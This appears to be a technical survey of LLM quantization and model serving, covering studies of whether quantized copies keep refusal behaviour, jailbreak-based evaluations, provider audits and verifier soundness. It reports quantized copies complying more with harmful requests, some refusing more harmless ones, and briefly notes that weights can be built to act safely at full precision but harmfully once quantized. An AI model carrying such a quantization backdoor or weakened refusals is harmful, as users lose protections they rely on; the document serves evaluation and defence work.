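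*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training to release Kimi K2 Thinking with its experts stored as 4-bit integers in groups of 32. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts as 4-bit numbers and uses 8-bit numbers elsewhere, according to the model card cited in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

For a model released in 4-bit form, such as gpt-oss, the 4-bit version is the reference. Expanding the gpt-oss weights to BF16 would make the file larger but would not recover a more accurate original. Each MXFP4 weight is a short binary number multiplied by a power of two, which BF16 can normally represent exactly, so the weights would keep their values. Converting them to a format with different representable values, such as Q4_K_M, would round them a second time and create a new variant to compare with the 4-bit reference.

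A 4-bit weight file does not determine the precision of the activations. One server may multiply the gpt-oss weights by 16-bit activations and another by 8-bit ones, so their outputs can differ.

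## Whether quantized copies keep their safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Someone who makes a 4-bit copy usually checks that it is still capable but, as Kaya notes, assumes without testing that it refuses the same requests as the original.

### Copies that kept their quality but refused less

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether good quality scores justify trusting that a quantized copy is still safe. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. Kadadekar measured quality on tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, mainly by comparing the outputs with reference answers. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and social bias.

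Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
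| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

GGUF copies with more bits changed much less. An AI judge's labels showed no change of more than 3 points in the refusal rate of any copy at Q5_K_M or above. The same was true of the six Q4_K_M copies, although Kadadekar rejected one of them after further safety checks.

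The exact figures depend on how refusals are counted. Using the AI judge's labels, the largest change was 51 points rather than 68 among GPTQ copies, and 8.2 points among Q3_K_S copies, so the Q3_K_S copy in the table would fall under the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the classifications, but no humans checked the labels.

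It is also unclear from this experiment how much of the biggest falls in refusal rate came from quantization. Quality scores rose by more than 8 points in the same copies, and rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in other software, so something such as a difference in how the software presented the prompts could have changed both scores. A user of such a copy would still get the lower refusal rate and couldn't detect it from the quality score.

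### Changed replies and changed rates

To control for this kind of problem, Kaya included an 8-bit copy of each model, which should be about as safe as the original. The study covers three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data. The original and each copy received the same prompts, and an AI judge labelled whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

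In one setting, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether they would continue it. With the 8-bit copies, the judge's label changed for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which was not significant for any model.

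With 4-bit copies, the label changed about twice as often. For Llama-3.2-3B, 52 replies became harmful and 52 stopped being harmful, so the rate of harmful replies stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-3B, 68 became harmful and 33 stopped, which raised the rate from 18.0 to 24.2 percent.

Kaya used McNemar's test to decide whether a split such as 68 to 33 could be due to chance. The test ignores the prompts whose label stayed the same and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. After correction for testing three models, the probability was about 0.002.

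Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand and estimated a much larger rise for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 33. Kaya's labels differed from the judge's mostly on replies that were cut off at the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya tended to label these harmful, and the judge did not. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

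The other setting used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise or reframe a request to get round a model's refusals, and let the models begin their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of the prompts in BF16 and 34.8 percent at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. At 4 bits, it stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 others. At 8 bits, its compliance fell by only 1.3 points, which was not significant. Neither of the other models' 4-bit copies changed significantly after correction.

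The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 15.2 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5 percent for the original, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

### The size of the rounding error and its pattern

Rounding the weights to 4 bits might disturb refusal because any change that large would, or because of which weights went up and which went down. To tell these explanations apart, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount in other patterns.

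Let *W* be a matrix of original weights and *E* the rounding error, so that the 4-bit copy uses *W* + *E*. If rounding turns a weight of 0.13 into 0.15, its error is +0.02. A "mirror" version uses *W* − *E*, which turns the same weight into 0.11. Kaya also made versions that shuffle the errors among the weights in each group of 64, and others that replace them with random noise of the same overall size. Further versions use half or twice the real error, turning 0.13 into 0.14 or 0.17. The table gives the change from the original in percentage points.

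| Change to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Mirror | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Shuffled errors (three versions) | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the real error | −17.8 | +10.7 |

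The shuffled and random versions did not shift in the same direction as the real copy, which they should have done if only the size of the rounding errors mattered. They averaged −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B and +0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B. Reversing the errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling them changed it almost in proportion. These results suggest that the specific rounding errors caused each shift.

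The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its shuffled versions fell by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real fall, so part of the effect may not depend on which weight received which error. The sample is also small, with only three versions of each kind, and neither mirror result was significant by itself.

Checking token probabilities could miss such a shift. With half the actual quantization error applied, Llama-3.2-3B's average log-probability on harmless replies fell by only 0.005 per token, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points. Among the 4-bit formats, MXFP4 lowered token probabilities on harmless replies the most in every model, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations almost unchanged.

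Measurements inside the models have not reliably predicted changes in safety behaviour either. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of their values. The real rounding errors moved both of Kaya's models along this direction, as predicted, but some versions whose behaviour did not change also moved along it. Kadadekar found that the direction itself was nearly the same in every quantized copy tested, including those that refused far less.

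### Opposite results for one model

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate was about 23 points lower for the AWQ copy than for the original, and about 21 points lower for the GPTQ copy. In Kaya's tests, the GPTQ copy's rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.2 points lower than the original's, and the AWQ copy showed no significant change. The Q4_K_M copy showed little change in either study.

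One possible reason is that Kadadekar measured refusal with AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, whereas Kaya's result comes from jailbreaks. But the compliance of Kaya's default 4-bit copy was also 5.0 points lower on SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe requests. On the 562 harmful requests with no opening supplied, its compliance fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percent, which was not significant after correction. Plainer requests therefore did not reverse the direction of the change for that copy, but Kaya did not test the AWQ and GPTQ copies on them.

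Another difference is that Kadadekar counted refusals, while Kaya counted replies that did what the prompt asked. A confused or evasive reply neither refuses nor complies, so a copy could both refuse less and comply less. For this alone to explain the gap, about a fifth of the replies would have to change from refusals into useless answers, which seems unlikely because the quality scores of Kadadekar's copies hardly changed.

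The most likely explanation is that the copies themselves were different. The rounded weights that AWQ and GPTQ produce depend on the software, its settings and the calibration text. Kadadekar and Kaya used different software, so their files almost certainly contained different rounding errors. Judging by Kaya's results, that could be enough to reverse the effect. The software can also fail outright, and Kaya left a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B out of the analysis because it was so badly damaged. Running both sets of files on the same prompts, with the same judge, would test this explanation.

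### How a refusal detector can create an effect

Many testers detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared the results of such a detector with labels from two people. The detector found only a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the detector's list of phrases did not match.

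If a detector finds a share *s* of refusals and correctly leaves a share *c* of other replies unmarked, a true refusal rate *π* produces a measured rate of

*m* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)

Suppose the detector never marks a non-refusal as a refusal, so *c* is 1. If it finds 80 percent of refusals in both the original and the copy, a true fall from 60 to 50 percent is measured as a fall from 48 to 40. The measured fall is in the right direction but too small. Now suppose both models refuse 60 percent of requests, but the copy phrases its refusals differently, and the detector finds 80 percent of them compared with 90 percent of the original's. The measured rate falls from 54 to 48 percent, although the true rate is the same.

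Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion weights on 520 AdvBench requests. Their corrected detector showed an average fall in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits. With an adjustment based on human labels, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The other point of lost refusals became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. For the adjustment, the team assumed that the detector makes the same kinds of error on the original and the copy, but they labelled only 100 replies, too few to test this properly.

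The average also does not show how widely the models differed. Measured with the corrected detector, refusals fell significantly in four of the eight models and rose significantly in none. The largest of these drops was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B.

### Comparisons of more methods

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks, partly with human labels. They compared four methods that quantize a finished model and two that train it further while applying the rounding. Both kinds could weaken safety, and no method was consistently best across models, benchmarks and bit widths.

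They found that the methods with further training were less safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, found instead that methods applied to a finished model lowered safety more, though every method they tested lowered it. The data used for the extra training may explain the disagreement, since that training can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B results show that quantization does not always make a model more compliant.

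*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared safety with other abilities in Qwen3-4B. With a simple 4-bit format, the model went along with 53.7 percent of requests to deceive, up from 42.7 percent in BF16. It complied with 19.0 percent of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests, up from 14.7 percent in BF16, while an AWQ copy complied with 11.0 percent. Each figure comes from a single run on 300 prompts, and the team calculated no confidence intervals. If the runs are treated as independent samples, chance could easily produce differences of up to about 6 points on SORRY-Bench and 8 on deception, and only the increase in deception is larger than that.

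Quantizing a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 4 bits raised its compliance with SORRY-Bench requests from 56.7 to 77.6 percent. The judge may have counted some nonsense as compliance, since 42 percent of the 4-bit copy's replies were largely repetition, compared with 3 percent in BF16. When asked for an insult, the copy produced sentence after sentence about "insinuating". A quality test would have caught this failure, because the copy's score on programming problems fell from 41 to 9 percent.

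### Truthfulness, bias and needless refusals

Whether quantization appears to make a model more or less truthful can depend on how the tester scores the answers. HaluEval includes a test of whether a model prefers a correct answer to an invented one. A tester can score each answer separately by the probability the model gives it, or list the answers as A and B and see which letter the model prefers. For SmolLM2-1.7B, Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points with one version of the separate scoring and by 0.8 points with another, but lowered it by 13.6 points with lettered answers.

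One reason is that quantization changes how strongly a model prefers whichever answer comes first. In the standard order of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct answer is always first. Abbas and colleagues found significant changes in 10 of 32 comparisons when models chose among lettered answers, but in none of 48 when each answer was scored separately. Most of the apparent changes in truthfulness therefore probably reflect a preference for a position in the list.

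Evidence on social bias is similarly mixed. When a question lacks the information needed to choose between two people, the right answer is "unknown". At 4 bits, one of the eight small models gave that answer significantly more often, by 2.6 points, and another gave it less often, by 0.8 points. Rath (2026) warns in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* that overall scores can fail to show a loss of fairness, and recommends testing for bias directly.

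Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and fairness in five European and Turkish language settings. Quantization consistently lowered both, and safety fell more outside English. Tests in English alone could therefore understate the loss for people who use other languages.

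A copy can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Across Abbas and colleagues' eight models, the average rate of such refusals barely changed at 4 bits, from 18.6 to 19.1 percent. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, two models from the same family.

### Quantizing with safety in mind

Most quantization methods try to keep a model's outputs close to the original's without treating refusals specially. Wee and colleagues changed that objective to move the quantized copy's token probabilities towards those of the finished chat model and away from those of the earlier base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions and refuse. Their method pushes away from the base model only on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most, which is where the effects of safety training should be strongest.

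The team tested models with 4-bit weights and activations on SafetyBench, which scores answers to questions about safety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 percent before quantization, 57.5 with the best standard method and 60.1 with the team's new method, which recovered about half of the loss. For Qwen2 7B, the scores were 69.4, 66.5 and 66.8, a gain of only 0.3 points over the standard method. Quantizing a 7-billion-weight model took 26 minutes with the new method instead of 22. SafetyBench accuracy doesn't directly measure whether a model will refuse a harmful request, so a quantized copy still needs a refusal test.

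Other methods protect or repair parts of the model. Al Hakim and colleagues identify the weights most important for safety and fairness and preserve them during quantization. They report that this reduces the damage without retraining. Chen and colleagues adjust the model after quantization to bring its safety back towards the original's. Wee and colleagues point out that this repair needs specially chosen data and works only when the activations stay at higher precision.

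### Testing a copy against its original

Using the same prompts for the original and the copy makes a small change easier to detect. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B with supplied openings, 18.5 percent of labels changed, equally in both directions. In that case, the 90 percent interval for the change in the rate extends about

1.645 × √(*r* / *n*)

on either side of zero, where *r* is the share of labels that changed and *n* is the number of prompts. With 562 prompts this gives 3.0 points, which matches Kaya's interval. Two separate sets of 562 prompts would have given about 4.5 points.

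A result that is not significant doesn't show that a copy is safe, because a small test can miss a large change. Kaya therefore set a margin of 5 points in advance and called a copy equivalent only if the whole 90 percent interval for the change fell within it. Llama-3.2-3B passed when the judge's labels were used. Kaya's own labels gave an estimated change of only 0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which was too wide to establish equivalence. If 18.5 percent of labels change, a tester needs at least 200 prompts to meet a 5-point margin, even if those changes cancel out exactly.

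The control shows how many labels change when quantization should do no harm, but the tester has to choose it carefully. Kaya's 8-bit copies rounded only the weights. Abbas and colleagues used LLM.int8(), which also rounds activations, and SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate was about 10 percentage points higher than in FP16. The 8-bit copy's labels also depended on which prompts the software processed together. Shuffling the 520 prompts changed 35 labels at 8 bits and only one in FP16. Such a copy is a poor control, and testing it requires keeping the batches identical or running one prompt at a time.

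Kadadekar proposes a screen that takes less work and looks for changes in how a model begins and words its refusals. It flagged all ten copies that refused much less often but lost little or no quality, including one that narrowly missed the "hidden danger" definition. It marked 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same copies, so it may work less well on others. People can also deliberately prepare weights that behave safely at full precision and harmfully once quantized, so the copy needs its own test even if the original has been tested thoroughly.

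The margin should also reflect how often the original complies with harmful requests. Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy 562 harmful requests without a supplied opening. The original complied with 9 and the copy with 24. The rate rose by 2.7 points, and the interval for that increase lies entirely within the 5-point margin, so the copy counts as equivalent to the original even though it complied more than twice as often.

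## The same weights on different serving platforms

Most people who use a large language model send prompts to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, and get text back through an API (application programming interface). They can't see which chip, number format or library produced the text, and these may change between requests.

### Three faults in one service

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why some users of the company's Claude models got worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reached Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company aimed for the same quality on every platform, which is a looser standard than identical output.

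The first fault was in routing, not arithmetic. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 percent of them, to servers configured for a coming version that could read 1 million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

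The other two faults occurred only on TPUs, and only in Anthropic's own API. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration that sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault affected the choice of tokens. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then draws one of them at random. The model computed these probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, so Google's XLA compiler converted some operations to FP32 to speed them up. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out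 of the draw.

Suppose one step computes the highest token probability as 0.7005 in FP32, and the next step keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. That probability rounds to 0.6992 in BF16, so the program discards the most likely token.

Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that the most probable tokens were going missing, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch between number formats, and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault. The TPUs used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens faster. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

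Engineers struggled to reproduce the fault because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. According to Anthropic, the code that demonstrated it gave correct results on CPUs, so a test on a CPU would have missed the fault. Aircraft developers test compiled software on the hardware it will run on for the same reason. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

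Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change in routing. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers customers use, where they can detect problems like the routing fault that would not appear on a correctly configured test server.

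InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. This criticism is fair for the compiler fault. Which tokens have the highest probabilities can be determined exactly, so that step can be tested without a benchmark. But to catch the fault, a unit test would have had to run on a TPU, with the batch sizes and surrounding operations of the real service.

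### One open model, many providers

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model without the developer's involvement. In October 2026, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot had begun testing other companies' versions of its models in 2025, after users complained about tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to request actions from other software, such as running a search.

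Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own API. One measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. The other, called F1, measures whether the provider's version calls tools in response to the same requests:

F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (provider's tool calls + official API's tool calls)

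The table shows some results from Moonshot's November 2025 tests of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2. vLLM is open-source serving software, and the other rows are companies.

| Service | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
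| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Nebius made 644 tool calls and the official service made 1,274, so an F1 of 50.6 percent means that both called a tool on about 485 requests. Nebius therefore made no call on about 790 requests where the official service did. Groq's calls were all correctly formatted, but it also called tools on a noticeably different set of requests from the official service.

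Six services, including vLLM and Together, called tools at about the right times but had schema accuracies between 72 and 76 percent. Such similar scores suggest a shared software problem rather than six separate kinds of damage to the weights. Moonshot advises providers to use guided encoding, which prevents the model from choosing tokens that would break the format. It also tells them to correct the labels of earlier tool calls before passing the conversation to the model, as its own API does automatically. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the patterns software uses to turn a conversation into one prompt. The official API's perfect score depends partly on the software around the model, so a provider could run the same weights correctly and still score lower.

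The official API's results also vary between runs. When Moonshot reran the tests, the API's F1 averaged 84 percent for this model and 76 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Moonshot accepts providers that score above 80 percent for the first model and 73 percent for K2 Thinking. The 73 percent limit is stricter than it looks, because it is only 3 points below the official API's own average. But the range of useful scores is narrow, since a service that called a tool on every one of the 4,000 requests would still score about 66 percent for K2 Thinking. The provider Chutes nearly did this, making 3,657 calls against the official API's 1,958, and scored 68.1 percent.

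Moonshot released a broader version of its provider tests alongside Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores users reported to wrong sampling settings. The new version therefore first checks that a provider enforces the required settings, and runs the other tests only if it does. Two image tests then check for mistakes in how the provider prepares pictures for the model. The AIME 2025 mathematics problems require long answers, which can expose quantization damage and errors in stored intermediate values that short tests miss. Moonshot also kept the tool-call test and runs a programming test that it has not released. The full process takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, which is more practical for a provider than for a user.

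### A statistical test of the whole output

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a cheaper and more general test that needs no correct answers, because it compares the service's text with text from the published weights. Most services draw tokens at random, so comparing a single pair of replies would prove nothing. Instead, the tester collects many replies to the same prompts from both sources and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

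In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each containing a random 100-character extract from Wikipedia, in one of five languages, for the model to continue. They collected ten continuations of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each source. To compare two continuations of the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If *S* is the average count over all such pairs, the test statistic is

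*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service)

If both sources follow the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and *D* should be near zero. If instead two reference texts match at 20 positions on average, two texts from the service at 24, and a mixed pair at 15, then *D* is 20 + 24 − 2 × 15 = 14.

To find out whether chance could produce such a value, the tester can pool all the texts, repeatedly divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate *D* each time. If only 8 of 1,000 random divisions give 14 or more, the probability of a value this high arising by chance is about 0.008. Gao and colleagues usually generated extra reference samples for this purpose instead.

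The test was first tried on known changes to five models: 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, a switch from FP32 to FP16, and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, its median detection rate was 77.4 percent, but it was much weaker at detecting the switch to FP16. Counting only exact matches between whole texts worked less well, because two random 50-token continuations are rarely identical.

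Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Llama models served by one of nine companies, and each test cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its text differed significantly from that of both the FP32 and the FP16 version of Meta's weights, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each comparison. Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. So many failures are very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

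A difference in the text need not make a service less useful. On programming problems, endpoints that differed more in their text also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (*R*² = 0.39). A pass is not conclusive either. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. Either the tested endpoints were not quantized or the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, and Gao and colleagues state that they shared no results with the company before publication.)

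*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much less sensitive. It detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time and usually close to 5 percent, which a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would reach by chance. Both studies counted matching tokens in texts of up to 50 tokens, yet their detection rates differed, so either rate may not hold for another model and set of prompts.

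### Faults that affect few requests

A test of average behaviour can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. At the initial rate of Anthropic's routing fault, a sample of 250 replies would have contained about two from the wrong servers, and in the worst hour about 40. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, an auditor might have seen no faulty replies or a long run of them.

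*Ventor-QTest*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent (2026), is designed to detect rare failures as well as average ones. It estimates the average difference from the reference model by sending short, restricted prompts many times and counting the answers. To detect rare failures, it generates long texts in separate runs and examines the runs that are least likely under the reference model. In 20 long runs on each of seven routes to hosted models, these extreme results varied by route. They matter to users who give a model long tasks, because one bad stretch can spoil the whole task.

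Other audits published in 2026 use less text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of one-token answers to everyday questions and limits each audit to a few hundred output tokens. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job and compares how often it picks each one. These probes are short enough to run often, but a one-token answer can't show errors that build up over a long text.

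### Telling the causes apart

Quantization, different kernels, a changed prompt template, other sampling settings and bugs can all change the text a service produces. A statistical test can detect a difference but usually cannot identify the cause, though some causes leave clues.

| Cause | What a tester may see in the outputs | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Replies more or less varied than the reference's | Estimating the settings from the replies |
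| Prompt template | Badly formatted or missing tool calls | Running the reference with the suspected template |
| Quantization | A shift in the text, sometimes clearer in long answers | Comparison with quantized copies |
| Kernels or 16-bit format | A shift often too small to detect | Details of the runtime |
| Bug | Anything from stray characters to occasional bad answers | Server records and tests of single operations |

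Temperature is the easiest setting to separate from the rest. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it calculates probabilities, so a low temperature favours the leading token. If there are only two tokens and one's logit is higher by 1, that token has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could explain. *API-TAIL* (2026) first estimates the temperature that best fits a service's replies, then counts how many replies are unusually unlikely under the reference model, so a changed temperature is less likely to be mistaken for a changed model.

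Quantization and different kernels are harder to tell apart, since both shift many probabilities slightly. A tester could compare the service with several candidates, such as a 16-bit version and various 4-bit copies, to see which fits best. But a good fit is only suggestive, because each quantization method produces different weights and a bug might have a similar effect. The size of the difference does not identify the cause either. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

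A change in behavior may also come from outside the served model. After new complaints about Claude in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, so testing the API alone would not have explained the complaints.

### How much variation to allow a provider

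Providers have good reasons to use different chips, libraries and batch sizes, and any of these can change the text a model produces, even when everything works as intended. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large statistical distances between copies of the same model even at Together, a provider it calls reputable. It warns that differences in serving software can cause false results.

*KBF* (2026) therefore first measures how much the reference varies between repeated queries and between configurations. It counts a service as different only if its behaviour falls outside that range. This protects honest providers, but the more the reference varies, the easier it is for a degraded copy to pass.

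The result of an audit also depends on the reference used for comparison. For open weights, an auditor can run the published file. For a closed model, *AgentProv* proposes checking resellers against the developer's own API. In late August 2025, that method could have led an auditor to blame Bedrock or Vertex AI for a difference in Claude's behavior, although the two TPU faults affected Anthropic's API but not those services.

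A low-precision label also doesn't prove that a copy is degraded. Some of the providers listed for Kimi K3 in October 2026 declared a 4-bit format, and others declared none. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the reference version itself has 4-bit (MXFP4) weights, like gpt-oss, and uses 8-bit activations. A provider that reports only "fp4" leaves out the precision of the activations, the prompt template, the sampling defaults and the library versions. With those details, a tester could rebuild the runtime and compare it directly with the one the developer evaluated.

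## Why a proof about the trained model may not hold for the deployed one

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, including those nobody has tested. The usual statement is robustness, which means that no input within a given distance of a chosen one changes the network's answer. For an input *x* and a distance *ε*,

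‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* implies class(*x*′) = class(*x*)

For an image, *ε* limits how much the pixels may change. A verifier is sound if every statement it reports as proved is true.

A proof about a model may not hold on another machine, even if the weights are the same. Most verifiers treat the network as a function over real numbers with unlimited precision, and no deployed model computes that function exactly.

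### One network, two statements

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the robustness problem in two ways. They first add a layer that outputs the expected class's lead over each other class, so the answer is safe as long as no output is negative. Let *D* be the set of inputs within the allowed distance. For the ideal function *f*, the verifier must prove

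*f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D*

For the deployed program, it must prove

*z* ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D* that the number format can represent, and for every output *z* that the runtime may return for *x*

The deployed version allows for several outputs because some runtimes change their reduction order between runs.

A statement that is true of a sum in exact arithmetic can be false of the sum a computer calculates, even with only three numbers. In double precision, a 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 has to be rounded. If the computer rounds down, it computes 2⁵³ + 1 as 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. If it subtracts first, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is 0 and adding 1 gives 1, which is the exact answer.

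Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every step, so the exact answer always lies between them. If the verifier subtracts first, no rounding occurs and it gets the interval from 1 to 1. This is a correct bound on the ideal value, but a program that adds first returns 0, which is outside it. If the verifier follows the program's order, its bounds after the first step are 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

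Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for a sum computed by a deployed program if it uses the same order, precision and rounding as the program. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs an order that produces the lowest possible result, and adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce it. They suspect that finding such an order is computationally intractable in general.

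Precision causes the same problem. In FP32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, but a verifier working in double precision computes exactly 1.

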